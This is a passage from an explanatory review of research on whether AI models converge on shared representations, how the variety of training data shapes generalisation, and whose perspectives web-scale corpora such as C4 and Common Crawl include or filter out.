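where c is a constant that depends on the mixture of real and random pairs. With enough data and successful training, similarity in the model therefore equals PMI, apart from the constant. The proof also needs a smoothness condition, because some tables of PMI values don't correspond to any set of vectors.

So far, the argument links the model only to its own observations. To link it to the world, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is lossless and one-to-one. Each event always produces the same observation, and no two events produce the same one. The word "thunder" then appears exactly as often as thunder does, and exactly as often alongside "rain". The PMI of the words equals the PMI of the events, and so does the PMI of the photographs:

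f_text(a) · f_text(b) − c_text = PMI of the events = f_image(a) · f_image(b) − c_image

The text model and the image model agree because each matches the world. Without the one-to-one assumption, each model still converges to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of its own data, but the proof no longer shows that these values match the world or each other.

The researchers acknowledge that real observation isn't like this. A photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description can't fully convey a total solar eclipse. They expect the amount of information that two kinds of data share to limit how similar models trained on them can become.

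They did find the predicted pattern for colour. They calculated the PMI of colours that appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and compared this with language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly matched the arrangement people perceive, with similar colours close together. But colour may be unusually easy to learn from either source, as the earlier comparison with words such as "before" suggested.

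### What the hypothesis implies about bias

Huh and colleagues note earlier evidence that large models can exaggerate biases in their data, but infer from the hypothesis that larger models should do this less. They add that bias would remain, and that "the model's biases will more accurately reflect the data's biases". They therefore predict that larger models will amplify bias less but still inherit it. They did not measure amplification themselves; a later section covers experiments that did.

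The prediction is about "certain kinds of bias" in larger models, so it doesn't cover the effect of broader data at a fixed model size. The researchers also predict that models will state fewer falsehoods as they grow, if the training data are diverse and lose little information about the world.

Reporting bias keeps the derivation from supporting a stronger claim. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 workers, half the nurses are women, as are half the people in other jobs. The local newspaper profiles every worker except four in five of the male nurses.

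| | In the town | In the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 50 | 50 |
| Male nurses | 50 | 10 |
| Women in other jobs | 450 | 450 |
| Men in other jobs | 450 | 450 |
| PMI of "nurse" and "woman" | 0 | 0.68 |

Being a nurse and being a woman are independent in the town, but not in the newspaper. If r(a, b) is the share of cases combining a and b that the newspaper reports, r(a) and r(b) are the shares for all cases of a and of b, and r is the share for all cases, then

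PMI in the reports = PMI in the world + log [ r(a, b) × r / (r(a) × r(b)) ]

For female nurses, the extra term is log₂ [ 1 × 0.96 / (0.6 × 1) ], or 0.68. It would be zero if the newspaper left out the same share of every group. Because it doesn't, a perfect learner ends up at 0.68, and reading more newspapers of this kind only makes it more certain of that figure.

If the town's photographers also neglect male nurses, an image model will learn a PMI of 0.68 too. Both models will then have learned the same association, even though it doesn't exist in the town. Adding a complete staff register of the town's 1,000 workers to the newspaper's 960 profiles would lower the PMI to 0.29. So a new source can reduce a reporting bias if its omissions are different, but not if they are the same. Neither kind of source would remove an association that really existed in the town.

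The derivation is about associations, so it has little bearing on viewpoint bias. Performance disparities raise a different problem, because a model has less to learn from when something is rare. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared how pairs of text models represent common English words and found more agreement on the more frequent ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so four times as many examples would halve the noise. If names or dialect words follow the same pattern, models will represent those used by small groups less reliably.

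### Counting shared neighbours

To measure agreement between models, Huh and colleagues used a mutual nearest-neighbour score. They took 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed closest to it. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model placed closest. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the items:

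score = average over items i of | N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i) | / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two models' lists of neighbours for item i, and k is the length of each list, here ten. If the lists for the tugboat share three items, its score is 0.3. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated models score about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items in the collection, or roughly 0.01 here.

Alignment scores between image and text models rose as the language models improved, but only to 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

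### Agreement among 15 million pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that 1,024 items were too few. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may just be some other vehicle, so both models choose it for lack of a closer one. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

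The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the examples they inspected, many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures that their filters had missed.

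When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, which is ten items out of 1,024 but 150,000 out of 15 million, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare the models to animals that live in the same place but perceive it differently, such as a bat, which senses echoes, and a tick, which senses heat.

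A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the test became harder. Ten neighbours among 15 million cover a far smaller region than ten among 1,024, and 0.008 is still thousands of times the score expected by chance. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. On another set of captioned photographs, the typical score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items, but scores were much more stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion.

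Koepke and colleagues accept that a fixed number of neighbours becomes a finer test as the collection grows, but they reply that scores fall much less between models with the same kind of input. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Shi and colleagues found a similar ordering. Each doubling of their collection cut the typical image-text score by about a third and the score for two vision models by about 14%, but hardly changed the score for language models that differed only in their random starting values. The finer test therefore explains why scores fall, but not why they fall so much faster between pictures and text.

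Another possible reply is that the captions are at fault. A language model can't arrange pictures by details that the captions omit, and the one-to-one assumption fails when one caption fits several pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each picture, or more pictures for each caption, the score fell even though the models hadn't changed. They treat this as a flaw in the measure.

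Longer captions, tested up to 500 words, also raised agreement, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. With these captions, when models ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity, vision and language models agreed only 51 to 58% as much as two vision models did. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85%, which suggests that the models share some fine detail as well as categories. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) gives more support to the coarse reading, since it reports much stronger agreement about the centres of clusters than about the items within them.

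The quality of the captions also affects whether better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levelled off for recent models on reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 21 language models. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.46 with scores on a general knowledge test. With careful human-written descriptions of photographs, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics.

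With clean captions, the scores also rose above 0.3, higher than those of some models trained on matching pictures with captions. Cleaner data made the shared structure easier to detect, but the scores stayed below the roughly 0.5 reached by two models with the same kind of input. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items at a time, though, so their results apply to the same coarse scale as the original test.

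### Correcting for chance

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to what models have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. First, some measures give unrelated representations a higher score when their vectors have more entries. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model produces 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Bigger models usually have more layers, so comparing them produces more such pairs.

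To correct for both problems, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded, τ, as the new zero:

calibrated score = max [ 0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ) ]

A raw score s of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score stays at 1.

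The correction affected some measures more than others. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the similarities of all pairs of items, including unrelated ones. The correlation between its scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

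Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on local neighbourhoods (which items are close to each other) but not on an overall geometry. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why models would share neighbourhoods but not distances. If models recognise the same attributes, they will all place a tugboat near a ferry, because both are boats with engines. But each model may weight "boat" and "engine" differently, which changes the distances.

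Koepke and colleagues instead suggest that the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that mostly disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap. Gröger and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their "local" neighbourhoods covered about 1% of the collection. At that scale, a neighbourhood can be little more than a broad category.

The loss of global agreement is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, because neighbour scores ignore exact distances. Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can create the loss. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, using the original method of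 preparing the vectors, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

But the trends also depended on how the researchers prepared the vectors. In one family, a simpler method reversed the trend for both CKA and the neighbour score. Because this choice can reverse the trends, they are weak evidence for either side's claims about reality.

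### What would the models be agreeing about?

Even if models agreed perfectly, that alone would not show what they had in common. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks with random parameters resembled each other more than trained ones did. Similar designs can evidently produce similar representations before any learning. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers' common habits and hardware may push models towards similar designs.

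In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models share a structure but separate this from four further claims: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Evidence for one of these need not support the others. They reject the last claim, which they take to be the Platonic hypothesis.

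Ramidi and Scharp give dragons as one example. The word for "dragon" sits close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Models can agree on these relationships even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that shared structure may come from the conditions under which people on Earth produce data. A stereotype that English and Portuguese speakers share could appear in the same way in both languages and in their pictures.

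Huh and colleagues could answer that their formal argument relies on weaker assumptions than this criticism implies. They allow an "event" to be any variable that labels observations, with no further physical meaning. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish this modest reading, in which models converge on shared statistics, from the stronger one, in which models recover the structure of reality. The modest reading avoids the philosophical problem, but it gives no reason to expect inherited biases to disappear, since the biases are among the shared statistics.

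Landau and Keren say the stronger reading requires explaining what makes a representation about one thing and not another. They borrow a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light sets off the same internal state as a dog, that state might stand for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog in such conditions, and a correlation can't show which. Similarly, a link between "nurse" and "woman" might reflect who works in hospitals, whom newspapers write about or what readers expect, and two models could share the link in any of these cases. Landau and Keren recommend studying how a model uses its representations for particular tasks, which requires looking inside one model as well as comparing it with others.

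## What changes inside a model when its training data become more varied?

To isolate the effect of variety, some researchers have built small artificial worlds in which they know every right answer. They change how varied the training examples are, hold most other things fixed, and examine the resulting models.

### One map from seven kinds of question

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, placed 5,075 real cities on a flat map and gave each a random identification number. A program wrote millions of statements about them, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which gives the distance between two cities. Six other tasks covered triangle areas, angles, polygon perimeters, the compass direction from one city to another, whether a city lies inside a ring of others, and whether two lines between cities cross. Small transformers learned to predict these statements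 one character at a time, without receiving any coordinates.

Models each trained on a different task arranged the same cities in very different ways. The distance task produced long threads of cities, the angle task a curved sheet, and the compass task separate clusters. In most cases Park could still recover the cities' coordinates with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read a quantity off a model's vectors. Most models had therefore learned where the cities were.

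To measure how alike two models were, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA), the global measure from the previous section. For each model, one makes a table with a row and a column for every city. Each cell holds the dot product of two cities' vectors, after subtracting the average vector of all the cities. CKA treats the two tables, K and L, as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine between them:

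CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

The score is 1 if the two arrangements have the same shape, even if one is a rotated, mirrored or enlarged copy of the other, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common. Suppose two models each represent a city by a single number. One puts Lisbon, Paris and Warsaw at −1, 0 and 1. The other puts them at −2, 1 and 1, so it doesn't distinguish Paris from Warsaw. Their CKA is 0.75, so two models can have a fairly high score despite a difference that matters for some questions.

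Park then compared models whose training tasks did not overlap. For example, one model might learn distances and triangle areas while another learned perimeters and the inside-or-outside task. Average similarity was much higher between models trained on two tasks than between models trained on one. In the last three of the six layers, it levelled off at about 0.85, and a third task added little. This partly supports one idea behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

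Every model processed 42 million statements in total, so longer training can't explain the result. Poor performance can't explain it either, because the single-task models were also accurate. However, each task supplied a million distinct statements, so a model trained on two tasks saw twice as many distinct statements as a model trained on one. Training a model on two million distinct statements about distance alone would show how much of the effect comes from having more distinct statements.

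No model learned line crossing when trained on that task alone, but models learned it when Park paired it with any other task. A model trained on all seven tasks formed a recognisable map of the world, visible in a plain two-dimensional projection of its vectors.

### New cities that stayed off the map

Park next tested whether this model could extend its map. He invented 100 cities in an Atlantic region he named Atlantis. He then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 100,000 statements about these cities, all from one task, along with a sample of the old data.

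After learning angles that involved Atlantis, the model could also answer other kinds of question about Atlantis, but after learning distances it could answer only questions about distance.

Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 possible pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance often did worse. When Park used a probe fitted to the old cities to locate the new ones, the errors were nearly ten times as large if the fine-tuning data had included distances. A model trained with Atlantis from the beginning placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location of Atlantis was not the cause.

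Models trained only on distance had also resembled the other single-task models least. Park calls such tasks "divergent" and suggests that they cause a model to store new cities outside the shared map during training. The evidence is a correlation, and only one of the seven tasks was clearly divergent, so distance may be unusual for some other reason.

In a follow-up, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested what happens when more varied data are added only during fine-tuning. They divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, and trained some models on data in which no statement mentioned cities from both groups. These models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on statements that connected the groups, from all seven tasks, did not join the maps. In 25 attempts, no model then learned to apply a new angle task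 across the two groups. Making such a model copy the internal vectors of one trained on mixed statements from the start helped it apply the task across them.

Even early variety in the training data didn't guarantee a good map. Yang and Park trained 278 models on the same mixed data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The models predicted their training data about equally well, but after fine-tuning on the new angle task within each group, their accuracy on the task across groups ranged from 7% to 50%. The quality of the map directly affected what a model could learn later. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates to the model's internal vectors raised across-group accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%.

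If language models behave similarly, text that connects two communities may help less when a model is trained on it only after it has learned separate representations of them. However, cities on a flat map are very different from communities, and neither paper tested this idea.

### Recognising old problems and solving new ones

A model can also learn a rule from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different problems a model must see in training before it can solve new ones in context.

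The problems were linear regressions of the form y = w · x + noise. Each task is like a shop with its own hidden list of prices, w. A customer buys various amounts of eight goods, x, and sees only the total, y, which includes a small random error. The model is given up to sixteen purchases from the shop, with their totals, and has to predict the total for the next purchase.

One way to solve the problem is to recognise the shop. The model compares the receipts with every shop it knows from training and gives each a weight:

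weight of shop i = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of the squared gaps between the totals on the receipts and the totals that shop i would have charged, and σ² is the variance of the random error, here 0.25. If there are two known shops, with E values of 0.5 and 1.5, their weights are 88% and 12%, and the model's estimate blends their price lists. This is the best possible method for shops in the training data, but it can fail badly for a shop unlike any of them.

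The alternative is ridge regression, which works out the prices from the receipts alone. It picks the price list w that minimises

Σ (y − w · x)² + σ² Σ wₖ²

The first term penalises a poor fit to the receipts, and the second penalises extreme prices. Ridge regression works for new shops as well as old ones.

With up to about 64 shops in the training data, the models behaved as if they were recognising shops, and they did poorly on new ones. As the number of shops grew, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The effect of adding more receipts without adding shops depended on how many shops the data covered. With up to about 16,000 shops, the extra receipts pushed the models towards recognition, but with more than about 32,000, they pushed the models towards ridge regression.

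The second half of this result is surprising because recognition gives lower error on the training shops, and training is supposed to reduce that error. Raventós and colleagues conclude that something in the training process favours the general method once there are enough tasks. The exact threshold has no wider significance because it changed with the setup. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 shops for a smaller model, and it roughly doubled whenever the number of goods doubled.

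In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined small models to find out why such a threshold exists. They used Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The models contained two circuits, meaning sets of connected parts that carry out a computation together. The memorising circuit summarises the sequence, identifies which training chain produced it and retrieves that chain's probabilities. The generalising circuit finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and predicts whatever tended to follow it.

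Gibson and colleagues describe the threshold as the result of a race between generalising and memorising. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as the number grows. The model therefore memorises first when there are few chains and generalises first when there are more, although long training can still replace the general method with memorising. Beyond a second threshold, the model apparently can't store the chains reliably, and the general method stays.

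Two theoretical papers fit this account. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on test data rises during training if there are few tasks and falls steadily if there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) considers documents drawn from a limited number of topics. With enough topics, the general solution appears first and is later replaced by a specialised one. The more topics there are, the longer the general solution lasts. A model that generalises well halfway through training may therefore no longer do so at the end.

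### How different the tasks must be

A model can be trained on many tasks that are nearly identical. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the number of training tasks from how widely they are spread. Each task was a vector of fixed length, so it could be treated as a point on a sphere. The researchers drew the training tasks from a cap around one point and controlled their spread by changing the angle from the cap's centre to its edge.

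When the angle was below about 120°, models did well only on tasks inside or near the cap. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost directly opposite the centre. Adding random error to the answers moved the threshold to about 135°. Neither the number of layers nor the number of dimensions affected the threshold.

A 120° cap covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions that Goddard and colleagues used for most of their tests. So the models extended their method to tasks they had never seen only after training on most of the possible range.

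The number of training tasks and how widely they were spread could not fully replace each other. Among 480 models, those trained on very few tasks failed even on new tasks from the same cap, while those trained on many similar tasks succeeded within the cap but failed outside it. Models needed many widely spread tasks to succeed both inside and outside the cap.

Broadly trained models also needed more examples. With only a few examples in the prompt, models trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting a line, while the broadly trained models performed about as well as that method. In the shop analogy, someone who knows that all shops charge similar prices can estimate the next bill after two or three receipts, while someone who expects any prices needs about as many receipts as there are goods. Gibson and colleagues also note that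 recognising a known chain takes a shorter sequence than working out an unknown one. Like stereotypes, strong expectations from narrow experience reduce the evidence needed when a new case is typical but mislead when it isn't.

Training data also have to vary in the right ways. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that the method a simplified transformer learns works for every weighted combination of its training tasks, called their span, but doesn't work properly beyond it. If no shop in the training data ever charged for bags, a model wouldn't learn to infer a bag charge from receipts, however much the other prices varied. Spanning all the tasks isn't always enough, since even the narrowest caps in Goddard and colleagues' experiment spanned all ten dimensions.

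*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the error of a similar simplified model. Adding training tasks lowers the error when the training and test tasks are similar, but can raise it when they are poorly matched.

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, found something similar in recordings of ground movement. They created 243 tasks by inserting different kinds of simulated earthquake signal into real background noise, and measured how similar the tasks were by using CKA to compare models trained on them. Giving more weight to diverse tasks in training helped only when the weighting favoured tasks like those in the test. This suggests that a speech recogniser for Glaswegians may benefit more from recordings from nearby towns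 than from the same number from forty distant countries.

### Facts tied to familiar contexts

A model can also learn a correct fact too narrowly. It might complete "the capital of Peru is" in a travel guide but not in a court report. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this problem with 100 artificial facts, each pairing one token with another, as "Peru" goes with "Lima". They placed the facts in sequences from ten contexts. In each context, two slots held the fact, and three meaningless tokens filled the other positions according to a set of probabilities.

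The researchers varied the share of contexts in which each fact appeared during training, from one in ten to nine in ten, while keeping the total number of times each fact appeared about the same. They tested a small transformer by giving it the first half of a sequence, which contained the first token of a fact, and checking whether it wrote a second half that contained the matching token.

All the models eventually recalled every fact in the contexts where they had seen it. In new contexts, models that had seen each fact in only one or two contexts made severe errors, and further training didn't help much. These failures occurred when the facts' position differed between contexts. When the position was always the same, low variety caused only a slight delay, because the model could use the position to find the fact.

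Higher variety slowed learning, even in familiar contexts, because the model had more patterns to separate from the facts. The best level of variety therefore depended on how long the model was trained. After about 3,000 steps, models trained with intermediate variety recalled facts best in new contexts, so a comparison at that point would have made high variety look harmful. By 4,000 steps the high-variety models were catching up, and by 16,000 they had made up for their slow start.

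Variety doesn't always slow learning. Kwon and colleagues found that models trained on several related types of regression began to improve sooner than models trained on one type, and they attribute this to structure that the types share. Park's line-crossing task, which models learned only when they were trained on other tasks too, may be a similar case.

To locate the cause of the failures, Behnia and colleagues transplanted parts of a model trained with high variety into models that then trained with each fact in only one context. The parts included:

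- the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector
- the attention layers, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones
- the unembedding layer, which turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token

Transplanting either the embeddings or the attention patterns largely restored the model's ability to put facts in the right place and reproduce the filler patterns, but it did not restore recall of the facts themselves. Transplanting the unembedding layer alone didn't restore recall either. Recall improved when the researchers transplanted the unembedding layer together with the embeddings or the attention patterns. The failure to recall facts therefore lay both in how the model represented its input and in how it converted that representation into a word.

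In another test, Behnia and colleagues showed how much internal representations matter by retraining only a model's unembedding layer and freezing everything else. A low-variety model barely improved when they retrained this layer on varied data. A high-variety model had perfect recall in new contexts even after they retrained the layer on narrow data, but its performance fell when they let the narrow data change its representations too.

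The high-variety models started slowly because their unembedding layer took time to train. The slow start disappeared when the researchers supplied a well-trained unembedding layer and kept it fixed.

### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

Image researchers had already studied missing combinations. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional neural networks, a type of model widely used for images, to identify both an object and the angle from which it was seen. One of their datasets contained realistic computer-generated pictures covering 25 combinations of five car models and five ranges of angle. A network might be trained on pictures of a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, then tested on a Thunderbird from the side.

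The researchers kept the number of pictures constant and increased the number of combinations of car and angle. Every car and every angle appeared equally often in each version of the dataset. As the combinations became more varied, the networks did much better on combinations they had never seen but somewhat worse on familiar ones. Xavier Boix, the paper's senior author, described this trade-off to MIT's news office when the journal version appeared in 2022, and warned against expecting a large amount of raw data to solve the problem (Zewe, 2022, *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*).

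Part of the loss may arise because the total number of pictures is fixed, so more combinations leave fewer pictures of each. The size of the loss also depends on the learner. In regression problems with a fixed number of examples, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared a "kernel" learner, which relies on fixed features, with one that learns its own features. Training on more varied tasks made both better at new tasks. That was the main effect on the feature learner, but the kernel learner also became less accurate on its training tasks.

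Madan and colleagues also looked for the source of the improvement in individual neurons, the units that make up a network. They scored each neuron on selectivity, S, which is high if it responds much more to one car than to the others, and on invariance, I, which is high if its response to that car hardly changes with the angle:

S = (a − b) / (a + b)

I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

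specialisation = √(S × I)

Here a is the neuron's average response to its preferred car, b is its average response to the other cars, and all responses lie between 0 and 1. A neuron that prefers the Thunderbird, with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and responses to the Thunderbird that vary between 0.8 and 1.0 across the angles, scores 0.8 on each of selectivity, invariance and specialisation. A neuron that responds fully to the front of a Thunderbird and to nothing else has an invariance of 0, so its specialisation is also 0. Other neurons specialised in angles regardless of the type of car, and the researchers scored them in the same way.

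Specialisation and accuracy on unseen combinations both rose with the number of training combinations. Specialisation was also higher when the researchers used separate networks for cars and angles. Those networks did far better than a shared network on unseen combinations, but no better, or slightly worse, on familiar ones. The researchers did not alter the neurons to see whether accuracy changed, so their evidence that specialisation caused the higher accuracy is weaker than the evidence from Behnia and colleagues' transplants.

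More varied training data could reduce some performance disparities. If a photo collection shows women mostly in kitchens and men mostly in workshops, a recogniser trained on it may do badly on a woman in a workshop. A collection of the same size with more combinations of people and places might help the recogniser separate the person from the setting.

### When all the data are wrong in the same way

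The data in these experiments were varied but truthful. Park's seven tasks all described one correct map, and each of Behnia and colleagues' facts had one right answer. The regression problems did include errors, but they were random and independent. The experiments therefore show how a model can escape an overly narrow rule, but they don't test whether variety removes an error that the sources share. They also don't cover the false cues that can arise when developers merge real datasets.

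If the map in Park's set-up had put Reykjavik 1,000 kilometres too far south, the distances, angles and compass directions would all have been consistent with the wrong location. A model trained on all seven tasks would have learned that location, and the consistency between tasks would have made the mistake harder to detect. If only the compass task had contained the error, its data would have conflicted with the data from the other six.

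A widespread stereotype resembles a fact that appears in varied contexts, as when novels, news reports and job advertisements all link nurses with women. In Behnia and colleagues' experiment, this variety was the condition under which a model learned to apply a fact in contexts where it had never seen it. The experiment used neutral tokens rather than stereotypes, but the same process could make it easier for a model to apply a shared stereotype in new situations.

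## Whose perspectives are in web-scale text, and which of them do models express?

The optimistic argument for broad data assumes that a large corpus contains text from people in many positions. Most of the text used to train language models comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of more than 300 billion pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the collection grows by three to five billion pages a month. Despite this size, an opinion gets into the training data only if someone who holds it posts it online, a crawler finds the page, and the page passes the developers' filters.

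### Who writes the web

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) points out that young people and people in developed countries are more likely to be online. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a minority of users, disproportionately from Western, educated and rich populations, produces most web content.

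Bender and colleagues cite surveys in which 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The Reddit survey is old, but it describes the people who helped to select the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, which came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, an open replica of that dataset, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents, and that the most common domains were mainly British and American news sites.

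Harassment drives some people off popular sites. Bender and colleagues describe research on Twitter users who received death threats and then had their accounts suspended, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed open. People who move to smaller sites, such as a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination, may disappear from the data because crawlers are less likely to find pages with few links to them. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media.

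*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google used to train its T5 models. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent an American server, but foreign hosting is unlikely to account for a gap that wide.

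Text from many countries doesn't necessarily represent many of their people. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, all extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two corpora built for training language models. Such articles can add countries to a corpus while leaving out the views of people who disagree with their governments.

### What a list of forbidden words removes

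Developers filter web crawls to remove duplicated pages, computer code, pornography and hate speech. Filtering reduced C4 from 1.1 billion English documents to 365 million. One rule discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, using a list originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages that this rule removed into 50 clusters by topic. Mainly sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages, and others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The rule was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned races or ethnic groups, and some of the pages it removed discussed same-sex marriage.

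The researchers also used a classifier, trained on tweets, to estimate the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. In the finished corpus, the classifier labelled 97.8% of pages as white-aligned and 0.07% as African American English.

The word list explains only part of this shortage. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier on a version of C4 made without the list and found African American English in 0.11% of documents. Dropping the list would therefore have raised the share by only about half.

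Deas and colleagues also found that the classifier was unreliable. They asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that it had flagged. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts flagged with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those flagged with the highest. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The dialect's true share is therefore probably even lower than estimated, and the removal rates in Dodge and colleagues' audit are less certain than they look.

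The readers judged 51% of the texts that contained the dialect unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Most of these appeared to be written by software, and some were by companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. A model trained on such text could learn a caricature of the dialect and little about its speakers' lives.

### Whose writing counts as high quality

Other filters score each page by how closely it resembles text that developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Applying this filter and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

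Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could match each one to census data about its area. The filter gave each article a probability of being high quality, and the researchers used regression to separate the influences on each school's average score. Each of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point:

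- an urban share of the county's population that was 14 points higher
- a share of adults with degrees that was 17 points higher
- local homes worth twice as much
- a school with four times as many students

Each of these effects is small, but they add up. For example, one school might be in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in a wholly rural county where 15% do. If the urban school also has four times as many students and homes near it cost four times as much, the regression predicts that its score will be about 13 points higher. But the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

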